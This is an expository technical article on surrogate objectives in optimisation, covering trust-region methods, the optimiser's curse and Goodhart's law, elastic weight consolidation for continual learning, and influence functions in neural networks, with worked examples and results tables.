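# Surrogate training objectives and how they diverge from the true objective

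## How a surrogate objective works and why it fails at a distance

A surrogate objective is a function that an optimisation method improves in place of the quantity people actually want to improve. It is used when the real quantity takes too long to compute at every step, or when nobody can compute it at all. For example, an engineer whose simulation takes hours per design might search using a quick approximation fitted to a few dozen past runs. A company that wants its chatbot to give answers people approve of cannot have people judge millions of training answers, so it trains the chatbot against a reward model, a second network that imitates a sample of human judgements. Improving the surrogate usually improves the real quantity at first, but if the search continues without correction, the surrogate can keep improving while the real quantity stalls or gets worse.

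The true objective, f, is the quantity one wants to improve, and the surrogate, s, is a function that is easier to evaluate and is used in its place. Both take the same input x, which may be a single number, a design, or the billions of parameters of a neural network. Most surrogates are built at a reference point, x₀, where they are most accurate. This point may be a set of parameters, a dataset or a policy (a rule, here usually a model, that gives each possible action or next word a probability). The approximation error at x is f(x) − s(x). The two functions have first-order agreement at x₀ if their values there are equal up to a constant and their gradients, the lists of slopes in each direction, are equal. The constant is harmless because adding 5 to a function does not move its minimum.

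In *Optimization with First-Order Surrogate Functions*, Mairal (2013) builds a general theory on nearly this definition. He also warns that in machine learning "surrogate" can also mean a fixed convex function that replaces the count of classification mistakes. This kind of surrogate has no reference point.

### How fast the error grows

Let h = s − f, after removing any constant. First-order agreement makes both the value and the slope of h zero at x₀, so Taylor's theorem leaves only a second-derivative term. For a step p in one dimension,

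h(x₀ + p) = ½ · h″(x₀ + tp) · p², for some t between 0 and 1.

The factor h″ is the difference in curvature between the surrogate and f at some point along the step. Doubling the step roughly quadruples the error, and the error at a given step length depends on this difference. The same argument in many dimensions gives Mairal's bound, |h(x)| ≤ (L/2) · ‖x − x₀‖², where L bounds how fast the gradient of h can change.

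Short steps work because the surrogate's error shrinks faster than the predicted decrease as the step gets shorter. Suppose the surrogate is the tangent to f at x₀, with slope G, and the curvature of f never exceeds L. A downhill step of length d lowers the tangent by Gd and lowers f by at least Gd − (L/2)d², so f is certain to fall for any d below 2G/L. Beyond that length the decrease is not guaranteed, and the surrogate's values don't show where the guarantee ends.

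A surrogate can also match the curvature of f at x₀. According to *Trust-Region Methods*, the fourth chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on numerical optimisation, the error grows with the cube of the step when the surrogate uses the exact second derivatives. The error is therefore much smaller close to x₀, but it can still be large far away, because a cube outgrows a square.

### A worked example

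Amir Beck's *Lecture 5*, a set of slides on Newton's method, minimises f(x) = √(1 + x²) in an example that can be worked by hand. The function is a smooth curve with its minimum at x = 0, where f is 1, and it gets straighter further out on both sides. Newton's method builds the second-order expansion of f at the current point, jumps to the minimum of that expansion, and then refreshes, building a new expansion at the point it reaches.

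The derivatives are f′(x) = x/√(1 + x²) and f″(x) = 1/(1 + x²)^(3/2). The expansion around x, as a function of the step p, is

m(p) = f(x) + f′(x)p + ½f″(x)p².

Its minimum lies at p = −f′(x)/f″(x) = −x(1 + x²). Each jump therefore moves x to x − x(1 + x²) = −x³.

| Jump | Start at 0.5 | Start at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −0.125 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 0.00195 | 2.36 |
| 3 | −0.0000000075 | −13.1 |

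The function has one minimum, and its derivatives are exact and free of noise, so only distance can explain the failure. The curvature of f is 0.30 at x = 1.1 and rises to 1 at the minimum. The expansion uses 0.30 everywhere, which puts its minimum 2.43 away from x = 1.1, when the true minimum is only 1.1 away. The step therefore overshoots to x = −1.33, farther from the true minimum than where it started. The curvature of f is even lower there, so the next expansion is worse.

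A start at exactly 1 should bounce between 1 and −1 forever. Beck's computer run on a two-variable version starts at (1, 1) and stays near that point for about thirty steps, but then converges. This is probably due to rounding, because a deviation from 1 roughly triples at each step, so an error in the sixteenth digit takes about thirty steps to show. From (10, 10), the same program overflows at the fifth step.

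### The trust region and the ratio test

The surrogate expansion predicts that the jump from 1.1 will reduce f by 0.90, from 1.49 to 0.59, which is below the lowest value f can take. The jump actually increases f by 0.18.

One remedy is to minimise the surrogate only within some distance of x₀. That neighbourhood is the trust region, and its radius has to come from somewhere. *Trust-Region Methods* takes it from the surrogate's recent record, using the ratio

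ρ = (actual reduction in f) / (reduction the surrogate predicted).

A ratio near 1 means that the two functions changed by nearly the same amount along the step. A negative ratio means that f went up. For the full jump from 1.1, ρ is −0.18/0.90, or about −0.20. If the step is limited to length 0.5, it lands at 0.6, where the expansion predicts a fall of 0.332 and f falls by 0.320, so the ratio is about 0.97. This step is about a fifth as long as the full jump, and its approximation error is about ninety times smaller, which is roughly what we would expect if the error grows with the cube of the step length.

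The textbook's rules for the ratio test are these:

- If ρ is below 1/4, cut the radius to a quarter.
- If ρ is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region, double the radius, up to a fixed maximum.
- Otherwise leave the radius alone.
- Separately, accept the step if ρ exceeds a threshold η, chosen between 0 and 1/4. If it does not, stay put and try again.

The radius grows only if the step reaches the edge of the region, because a shorter step gives no reason to think the radius was limiting it. In the example, the step to 0.6 meets the conditions, so the radius doubles to 1. The next full jump, of length 0.82, now fits inside. It lands at −0.216 with a ratio of 0.68, which is high enough to accept the step but too low to enlarge the region. After that, each full jump cubes the distance to the minimum, which quickly shrinks towards zero. Starting with a radius of 4 would have wasted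 one evaluation, because the method would try the full jump, reject it, cut the radius to 1 and land at 0.1 with a ratio of 0.82.

*Trust Region Methods* (Gleich, 2026) notes that a very small radius gives a short step straight downhill, while a large one gives the full Newton step, provided the surrogate curves upwards. *Lecture 24* (Chen, 2025) states that the gradient of f goes to zero if f is smooth and bounded below, the surrogate's curvature stays bounded, each step achieves a sufficient share of the reduction available on the surrogate, and η is above zero. This does not guarantee finding the minimum, but it rules out the runaway in the table.

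*Adaptive Reduced-Basis Trust-Region Methods for Defect Identification in Elastic Materials* (2026), which uses a compressed model in place of a full simulation, points out that staying inside the trust region is not enough to ensure progress on the true objective. The two objectives agree there only up to some error, so a step that improves the surrogate by less than that error may raise the true objective. This is why the acceptance test is needed. The paper sets its region by a plain radius, although a formula for bounding the error exists, because such formulas considerably overestimate the error in practice.

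The ratio test requires one evaluation of f at the new point. This is easy for √(1 + x²), but it may not be feasible when f is the approval of human readers or the likelihood of data under a model nobody can normalise. In those cases, people substitute something else in the numerator. *Trust Your Targets* (2026) applies the ratio to target propagation, a way of training neural networks in which each layer aims at a target for its own output. The measured improvement there is the fall in the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output, which is itself a surrogate for the loss. The ratio can therefore detect a bad approximation to this surrogate, but not a gap between the surrogate and the loss.

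### Three sources of error

In the valley example, the error came from keeping only the first few terms of a series. This kind of error is the easiest to control because it vanishes at the reference point, grows at a known rate, and can always be reduced by taking a shorter step and then refreshing the approximation.

Outdated data cause a different kind of error. Many surrogates are averages over samples drawn from a particular distribution, such as the answers a language model gave before its last hundred updates. Once the model changes, the relevant average is over the answers it would give now, so the old average can be wrong even if every individual score is correct. The policy-gradient surrogate in reinforcement learning has this weakness because it reuses actions sampled from an earlier policy. The error depends on how far the distribution has moved, which can be a long way for a small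 change in parameters or hardly at all for a large one.

Two measures of that movement recur throughout the subject. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of Q from P is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(i) · ln(Q(i)/P(i)),

the average, over outcomes drawn from Q, of the log of how much likelier Q makes them than P does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

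Suppose an old policy gives answer A or answer B with probability 0.5 each, and the updated policy gives A with probability 0.8. The total variation distance is 0.3. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.8 · ln(1.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.4), or about 0.19 nats, and in the other direction it is 0.22. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the average score over old samples is 0.5, while the new policy's average is 0.8. This error equals the total variation distance, and for scores between 0 and 1 it is never larger. KL divergence bounds the error indirectly, because total variation is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. With the KL of 0.19, that bound is 0.31.

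Total variation and KL differ on rare outcomes. Suppose the new policy gives probability 0.01 to an answer that had probability one in a million under the old policy. Total variation is only 0.01, while KL is 0.08 nats, eight times as much, and would be infinite if the old probability had been zero. The larger value is a useful warning, because samples from the old policy would contain almost no examples of that answer. KL also adds up along a sequence, so an average drift of 0.01 nats per word becomes 5 nats over a 500-word answer, while total variation can never exceed 1.

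The remaining source is a model fitted to limited data. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, start from the classical standard for a local model, which they call fully linear. Within a region of radius Δ, the error in value must be at most a constant times Δ², and the error in gradient at most a constant times Δ, so both must vanish as the region shrinks. A Taylor expansion of a smooth function meets this standard. The networks Bian and Xie fitted do not, because a trained network is slightly wrong even at the centre of its data, and its gradient error has a floor that no reduction in radius removes. By this standard, none of these networks can be trusted at any radius above zero.

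A fitted surrogate can fail close to the reference point as well as far from it. A step down the surrogate's gradient is guaranteed to initially decrease the true objective f only while the true gradient is larger than the gradient error. Near a minimum of f, the true gradient shrinks toward zero, but the error remains. Taking smaller steps doesn't reduce this error, though better data or a better fit might.

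How much a surrogate's errors matter depends on how the surrogate is used. Bian and Xie ran a base method that used only values of f, not derivatives, on 117 benchmark problems, and it solved 67 to high accuracy. When they used a network to propose extra points and checked each one against the true objective, the method solved 84. When they replaced the method's own gradient estimate with the network's gradient, it solved 65. Dropping gradients from the network's training data cut the share of its steps that passed the check from 0.703 to 0.148. The gain was partly due to the weakness of the base method, however. Adding the same network to a stronger solver lowered its count from 88 to 86.

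These sources combine in a reward model, because it is a fitted model and the answers it learned from usually came from an older policy than the one now in training.

### Why an optimiser finds the errors in its favour

Choosing the candidate with the best surrogate score introduces a bias, even if the surrogate's errors average zero over all candidates. When higher scores are better, the chosen candidate probably has a good true value, but it probably also has an error that raised its score. On average, the surrogate therefore overstates the true value of the candidate it selects.

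Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are each truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but the chosen option is worth 0. This gap, the expected disappointment, shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because noise then determines the choice less often. It shrinks more slowly than the paper reported, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a *Correction* that traced the wrong figures to a faulty simulation. With true values one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At two units apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

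Real measurements have the same problem. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study firms that run a randomised experiment and deploy the best-performing treatment. That treatment's measured result is too high on average, because a treatment is more likely to be chosen when noise inflates its result.

Searching over more candidates inflates the winner's surrogate score further, though slowly. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this inflation a selection tax. For N candidates with mean-zero errors of scale σ and no heavy tails, they prove that it is at most 2σ√(ln N), and that it can grow at that rate when the errors are normal. The largest of a thousand standard normal draws averages about 3.2 and the largest of a million about 4.9, so searching a thousand times as many candidates increases the inflation by about 50%.

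That slow growth depends on errors of similar size everywhere, but surrogates tend to have small errors near their data and large ones elsewhere. High average accuracy then doesn't protect against a bad choice. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can explain almost all the variation in the true objective (an R² as close to 1 as one likes) and still rank the worst candidate first. For example, a surrogate could score all but one of a million designs perfectly and give the worst one the top score. Its average error would be negligible, but it would still select the worst design. Overrating a mediocre design can get it built, while underrating it does no harm because nobody was going to build it anyway.

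The same bias affects gradient methods, though through a different mechanism, since they don't rank a list. The gradient of the surrogate is the gradient of f plus the gradient of the error. Early on, the gradient of f is usually much larger, so following the sum improves f. As x nears a point where f is flat, most of the surrogate's gradient comes from the error, and further steps mainly increase the error.

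Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that treats each estimate as evidence and pulls it towards the value expected beforehand, more strongly the noisier the estimate is. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with equal spread, the correction halves each estimate's distance from the prior mean. When every candidate has the same prior and equally noisy estimates, the correction makes the expected value of the winner accurate but doesn't change which candidate wins. When some estimates are noisier than others, it can change the winner, and this is where it would help most. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, which is usually unknown far from the reference point.

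### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart described a broader version of the problem, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, only some of which involve distance.

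Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the optimiser's curse. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting on the measure selects for noise as well as the goal. This happens even when the candidates come from the same distribution used to check the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system away from a reference point, into a region where the old relationship between the surrogate and the true objective no longer holds. This can happen in two ways. In "model insufficiency", the relationship is the same everywhere, but the surrogate is a simplification that fits only the initial region. A machine-learning example is a low-degree polynomial whose missing higher-order terms were small in the data but grow large where the optimiser goes, which is the general form of the √(1 + x²) failure.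 In a "change in regime", the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. A change in regime is worse for an optimiser because measurements taken before the boundary may not reveal it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

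Causal Goodhart comes from intervening. A forecast of wind speeds may be accurate until someone uses it to site many windmills, which slow the wind. This overlaps somewhat with the problem of outdated data, since the records describe the world before the intervention, but distance is not essential. A teacher who alters one pupil's grade breaks the link between that grade and learning. Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. In a familiar and possibly invented story, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Such a party may well exploit extremal Goodhart by steering towards regions where the measure is wrong.

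The distribution of the errors partly determines whether selecting hard on a surrogate gives a smaller gain than the score suggests or makes the outcome worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest case, a measure equal to the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law holds, in which the measure overstates the goal but a higher measure still means a higher goal on average. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the measure, so beyond some level a higher score tends to mean a worse option.

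## Taylor expansions around a trained network

The second-order expansion that overshot on √(1 + x²) is a common surrogate in machine learning, where researchers usually build it at the parameters of a network that has finished training. Call those parameters θ*, the training loss L, and the move away from them Δ = θ − θ*. The expansion is

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

Here g is the gradient of L at θ*, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes when parameter j moves. If training reached a minimum, g is zero and only the curvature term remains:

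L(θ) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½ Σ hᵢdᵢ².

The sum on the right uses the eigenvectors of H as axes, so hᵢ is the curvature along axis i and dᵢ is the distance moved along it. A move of 0.1 along an axis with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.5, as does a move of 10 along an axis with curvature 0.01.

At a minimum θ* of the loss, the gradient is zero, so any quadratic with its minimum at θ* matches the loss's gradient there, whatever its curvature. The quality of the surrogate therefore depends on getting the curvature right. *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh et al., 2023) cites earlier measurements in which most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian lie near zero, which means the loss has little curvature in most directions. Along these directions, the quadratic predicts almost no change in the loss at any distance, and the actual change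 depends on the higher-order terms that the expansion leaves out.

### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns task A and then task B usually loses much of its skill at A, because B's loss doesn't measure performance on A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The direct remedy is to minimize the true objective, L_A + L_B, by training on both datasets together. But A's data may no longer be available, and storing and replaying every task's data takes more storage and compute as tasks accumulate.

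Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, keep L_B and put a quadratic in place of L_A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where θ* now holds the parameters at the end of task A and λ sets how much the old task counts. Each term acts like a spring that pulls one parameter back to its old value, and Fᵢ is the stiffness of the spring. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. After task A, all the information in A's data is in the posterior distribution over the parameters, which is far too complicated to write down. EWC approximates it with a normal distribution around θ*, and the logarithm of a normal density is a quadratic.

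The stiffness Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is the squared derivative, with respect to θᵢ, of the log-probability that the model gives to an example's label, averaged over A's examples. Computing it takes only first derivatives, and the result is never negative. Near a minimum, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian if the model's probabilities match the true ones, so it can stand in for the curvature. Keeping only the diagonal makes storage manageable, because a network with a million parameters has a million diagonal entries but a trillion entries in the full matrix.

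The diagonal penalty ignores interactions between parameters, which causes errors even very close to θ*. Suppose A's loss depends on two weights only through their sum, L_A = ½(w₁ + w₂)², with old values of zero. All four entries of the Hessian are 1, and the diagonal penalty is ½(w₁² + w₂²). Raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 leaves L_A unchanged, while raising both by 1 increases L_A by 2. The penalty rises by 1 in both cases, so it is the same for a harmless move and a harmful one. Shorter steps don't fix this, because the loss and the penalty both scale with the square of the step, and changing λ doesn't either, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

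Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in which each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot task A as it learned task B. A penalty with the same stiffness for every weight preserved more of A but left the network too little freedom to learn B properly. With EWC, the network remembered A and learned B. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1 out of a possible 10, while with it the agents learned to play several games.

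### How far the quadratic holds

Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, work out when descending such a surrogate also lowers the true objective. Let F be the average loss over K tasks, let F̃ be the version that replaces the K − 1 old losses with quadratics, and let ŵₖ be the parameters at the end of task k. A sufficiently small gradient step on F̃ is certain to lower F if

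‖∇F̃(w)‖ > (1/K) Σ (δ‖w − ŵₖ‖ + ρ‖w − ŵₖ‖²),

with the sum over the old tasks. The constant δ bounds the error in the estimated Hessians, and ρ bounds how fast the true Hessians change as the parameters move. The right-hand side is therefore a bound on the error in the surrogate's gradient. A bad Hessian estimate contributes an error proportional to the distance moved, while the missing higher-order terms contribute one proportional to its square. During training the left side shrinks and the distances tend to grow, so a run can start out satisfying the condition and later violate it. Yin and colleagues also construct a case, with two tasks and one parameter, in which the two gradients point in opposite directions once the condition fails.

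This suggests that training for longer on each new task can hurt performance. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained networks on 20 tasks in sequence and measured average accuracy over all 20 at the end. They used both EWC and a Kronecker-factored penalty, which, unlike EWC, captures interactions between weights in the same layer. The Split CIFAR benchmark in the table divides the 100 classes of a photograph dataset among the tasks.

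| Passes through each task's data | EWC, permuted MNIST | Kronecker, permuted MNIST | EWC, Split CIFAR | Kronecker, Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.8% | 82.9% | 29.4% | 31.6% |
| 8 | 56.1% | 93.0% | 38.4% | 47.3% |
| 32 | 56.9% | 96.0% | 44.0% | 59.9% |
| 128 | – | – | 37.0% | 53.1% |

Training on all the tasks at once reached 96.8% on permuted MNIST and 62.6% on Split CIFAR. The Split CIFAR columns show the rise and fall that the theory predicts. The permuted MNIST columns differ only in the quality of the curvature estimate, and the better estimate turns a decline into a steady gain. But on a third benchmark, in which each task rotates the digits by a different angle, EWC kept improving up to 32 passes, from 47.7% to 62.4%. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of the surrogate, since it depends on how well the network first learned each task. EWC did much worse here than in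 the original experiments, where error rates grew only modestly over many permutations, so its results evidently depend a lot on the training setup.

Lanzillotta and colleagues measured the approximation error on five rotated-digit tasks, using a network small enough (three hidden layers of 50 units) to compute the full Hessian. After training on later tasks, they compared the actual rise in an old task's loss with the rise predicted by the expansion at that task's optimum. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the parameters ended 1.23 away from the old optimum on average, the old loss rose by 0.30, and the prediction was off by 0.15. At a learning rate of 0.01, they ended 8.19 away, the loss rose by 2.26, and the prediction was off by 1.55. The prediction error was therefore half of the actual rise after the short move and about two thirds after the long one. The standard deviations of both errors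 were about as large as their averages.

These errors come from the exact Hessian, so EWC's diagonal approximation would probably do worse. They grew about tenfold over a distance 6.7 times as long, whereas cubic growth would have raised them about 300-fold. The cubic rule describes small steps, and these moves were probably too long for it. EWC also drops the gradient term, on the assumption that training reached a minimum. At the low learning rate, dropping that term raised the error from 0.15 to 0.26, so the gradient was evidently not negligible, presumably because training at such a low rate had not finished.

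Computing the full Hessian of a larger network takes too much computation, so for these networks Lanzillotta and colleagues moved the trained network varying distances, either along its directions of highest curvature or in random directions, and compared the changes in loss. Within some radius, the loss changed more along the high-curvature directions, as the quadratic approximation predicts. Beyond that radius, the difference disappeared. The radius was similar across tasks and random seeds, and larger for larger networks. This is only a rough test, because the approximation can rank the directions correctly and still predict the wrong losses.

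Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, plotted an old task's loss on the plane in parameter space through three trained networks. They argue that the contours contradict EWC, whose penalty implies ellipsoids of fixed shape. The argument is sound in principle. Any flat slice through an ellipsoid is an ellipse, so a single slice with contours of another shape rules out an exact quadratic. But they didn't fit a quadratic and measure its error, so the plots can't show how much the difference in shape matters near the old optimum.

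### Better penalties and replay

One remedy is to use a penalty that deliberately overestimates the loss. *Continual Learning by Asymmetric Loss Approximation with Single-Side Overestimation* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2019) builds on synaptic intelligence, a relative of EWC that sets the strength of each parameter's penalty by how much the loss fell as that parameter moved during training. A parameter approaches its final value from one side, so training reveals the loss only on that side. When Park and colleagues plotted the loss on both sides, it often rose much more steeply on one of them, so a symmetric penalty can underestimate the loss on the unseen side. Their method multiplies the penalty on the unseen side by a factor a.

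On 100 permuted-MNIST tasks, average accuracy was 62% with the symmetric penalty (a = 1), 79% with a = 2 or 3, and 75% with a = 5. On 30 tasks, the asymmetric penalty raised accuracy only from 92% to 94%. Synaptic intelligence reached 75% on those 30 tasks, so most of the improvement over it came from Park and colleagues' other change, a more accurate formula for the stiffness on the side that training covered. Penalizing the other side more heavily seems to matter mainly when many tasks follow and the parameters have more opportunities to drift there.

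Better curvature estimates reduce δ in the condition above. The Kronecker penalty did this but took five to ten times as much computing time as EWC. *Continual Learning with Quasi-Newton Methods* (Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme, 2025) proposes an alternative called CSQN that works with any architecture. CSQN measures how the gradient changes along 10 or 20 random directions around the old optimum and adds this information to EWC's diagonal. In two of the paper's four benchmarks, the tasks are groups of classes from larger image datasets, and in another they are five different image datasets. The table gives average accuracy after the last task.

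| Method | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-10/100 | Split TinyImageNet | Five image datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 58.7% | 50.5% | 23.9% | 33.0% |
| EWC | 79.3% | 61.4% | 44.6% | 70.6% |
| Kronecker | 94.7% | 61.1% | 45.0% | 77.6% |
| CSQN, 20 directions | 86.2% | 66.4% | 45.5% | 79.2% |
| Replay of stored examples | – | – | 37.8% | 77.5% |

CSQN beat EWC on all four benchmarks, but the Kronecker method did much better than CSQN on the rotated digits. The version of CSQN in the table also stores about 21 network-sized vectors per task. A variant that saves memory by keeping the extra curvature only for the latest task still beat EWC on all four. Neither method changes ρ, so the error from the missing higher-order terms remains.

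Gradient projection memory, one of the methods Lanzillotta and colleagues analyse, avoids the expansion altogether. It stores the inputs that each layer received on old data and permits only weight changes that leave the layer's output on those inputs the same. If this constraint holds exactly in every layer, the network's outputs on the stored data cannot change, however far the parameters move. In the rotated-digit experiments, the method forgot little at either learning rate. Two methods that rely on derivatives taken at the old optimum did equally well at the low rate, but at the high rate they performed about as badly as plain training. The drawback of gradient projection memory is that each new task leaves fewer directions in which the weights can move.

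Replay mixes a small stored sample of old examples into later training. The sample's loss is also a surrogate for the full old loss, but its accuracy doesn't depend on staying near one set of parameters. Verwimp and colleagues found that replay with only 50 or 100 stored examples per task kept networks in the same low-loss region as the first task's solution. However, the new task pulls the network towards the edge of that region, where the sample's loss is the least accurate approximation of the full old loss. After training, the loss on the stored examples was near zero, while the loss on the rest of the old data had risen considerably.

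As a simple correction, Verwimp and colleagues finished each task with 1 to 20 updates on the stored examples alone, to move the network back from the edge. With 100 stored examples in total, this raised accuracy on digits from 72.9% to 82.3%. With 1,000 it helped much less (90.2% to 91.8%), and on CIFAR-10 photographs the gain was within the noise. Which surrogate is better also depends on the benchmark. In Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme's results, replay was about seven points behind EWC on TinyImageNet and about seven points ahead on the five image datasets.

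### Influence functions

The quadratic expansion can also predict where the minimum would move if the training data changed. Researchers want this in order to find which examples are responsible for a prediction, without retraining the network once per example. Suppose we give example x an extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε·l_x(θ), where l_x is the loss on x. At the new minimum θ_ε the gradient is zero:

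∇L(θ_ε) + ε∇l_x(θ_ε) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H·(dθ/dε) + ∇l_x(θ*) = 0, and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇l_x(θ*).

This derivative is the influence function, from 1970s robust statistics. If L is an average over N examples, removing x means setting ε = −1/N, so the predicted parameter change is (1/N)·H⁻¹∇l_x(θ*). The dot product of this change with the gradient of the loss on a test example predicts how that loss would change.

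We can check the formula on the mean of ten numbers, which minimises the average of ½(θ − xᵢ)². Here H is 1, and the gradient on a point 5 above the mean is −5. The formula predicts that removing this point lowers the mean by 5/10, or 0.50, but the true drop is 5/9, or 0.56. If five of the ten numbers lie 5 above the mean and we remove them all, the formula adds five effects of 0.50 and predicts a drop of 2.5. The true drop is 25/5, or 5.0.

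The loss in this example is exactly quadratic, so the expansion in θ has no error. The error comes from treating the response to ε as linear. The formula uses the curvature of all ten points, although removing five halves it. In general, when a fraction q of the data is removed in this way, the prediction is 1 − q times the true value. This error is negligible for one example in a million, so if the formula fails for single examples in a large dataset, something else must be the cause.

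### What influence functions predict in networks

The derivation's assumptions fail in a neural network. The loss has many minima, training usually stops before reaching one, and the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. To make the Hessian invertible, practitioners add a small positive number to every eigenvalue, which is called damping.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the formula's predictions with actual retraining. They retrained each of several networks 20 times from its original starting point, leaving out a different training example each time, and recorded the changes in test loss. On a tenth of MNIST, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was −0.55 for a simple network, −0.16 for the image network AlexNet and 0.09 for ResNet-20. When they instead retrained from the already trained parameters,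 the correlations were 0.22, 0.51 and 0.02. With only 20 deletions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance. The −0.55 also seems to come from a few extreme points, since the rank correlation for the same network was 0.01. For logistic regression, where the formula's assumptions hold, predictions and retraining agreed closely.

They then asked whether the formula predicts something else accurately, and found that it does. Take the trained network and minimise

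(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ*, xᵢ)) − (1/N)·l_x(θ) + (κ/2)‖θ − θ*‖².

The first term penalises disagreement D between the new and old predictions on the training data. The second raises the loss on the deleted example, and the third, where κ is the damping, penalises moving the parameters. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. The correlation between its effects on test loss and the influence predictions was 0.98 for the simple network, 0.99 for AlexNet and 0.81 for ResNet-20.

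Most of the mismatch with retraining came from the difference between this problem and retraining from scratch. The error from linearising was much smaller, at least when Bae and colleagues deleted a single example, though it rose sharply as they deleted more. They conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the solution to this problem rather than the result of retraining, and that the approximation is still useful for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples. This seems right, but the new target is easier to predict, because two of its three terms hold the network near θ* and so act as a soft trust region around the point where the formula is accurate.

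Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, studied what happens without those restraints. They prove an upper bound on the distance between two training runs that start from the same parameters and differ only by a weight of order ε on some of the data. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, the bound is

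C·ε·S·(1 + exp(2AS)),

where C and A are constants that depend on how steep and how curved the losses are. An influence prediction assumes that this distance stays proportional to ε with a moderate constant, and an exponential in S eventually breaks the assumption.

An upper bound can be far larger than the actual distance, so they measured the distance too. They started from a checkpoint of the language model BERT, partway through fine-tuning to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and a checkpoint of a ResNet partway through training on CIFAR-10. They continued training from each checkpoint twice, once normally and once with extra weight on 16 training examples, keeping the batch order and all random choices the same. For both networks, the distance grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then at a lower rate. In the slower phase, the fitted rates were between 30 and 130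 per unit of S. At a rate of 100, the distance doubles whenever S grows by 0.007, which takes about 350 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, a common setting for fine-tuning BERT.

Their second experiment tested how well the predictions held as training continued. They lowered the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. At every step, they compared the resulting 512 changes in loss with influence scores from the starting checkpoint. They repeated the procedure nine times. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, fell quickly, and then fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily.

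The two papers' results are more compatible than they seem. Bae and colleagues trained on their anchored objective for half as many passes as the original training, or 500 for the simple network, and the predictions stayed accurate. Schioppa and colleagues did not anchor the network, and the predictions gradually lost accuracy. How far apart the two versions of the network move seems to matter more than the number of steps.

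Schioppa and colleagues developed a method for correcting wrong predictions that works within this short range. For each wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the right answer for the test case, and fine-tuned on them for at most 50 steps. On film reviews, this corrected far more mistakes than doing the same with random examples that shared the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, where the influence scores were less accurate, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

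### Differentiating through the whole training run

The formula with H⁻¹ describes a minimum and takes no account of how training got there. One can instead differentiate the training process itself. Let δₜ be the derivative of the parameters at step t with respect to ε. Differentiating one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)δₜ − η∇l_x(θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t and I is the identity matrix. The last term is the direct effect of the example at that step. The factor in front of δₜ carries earlier effects forward, because a network that has already moved a little has different gradients from then on. Schioppa and colleagues point out that TracIn, a popular method that adds up the direct effects over training, leaves this factor out. The result of the full recursion is a metagradient, the derivative of a training run's outcome with respect to a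 choice made before it began.

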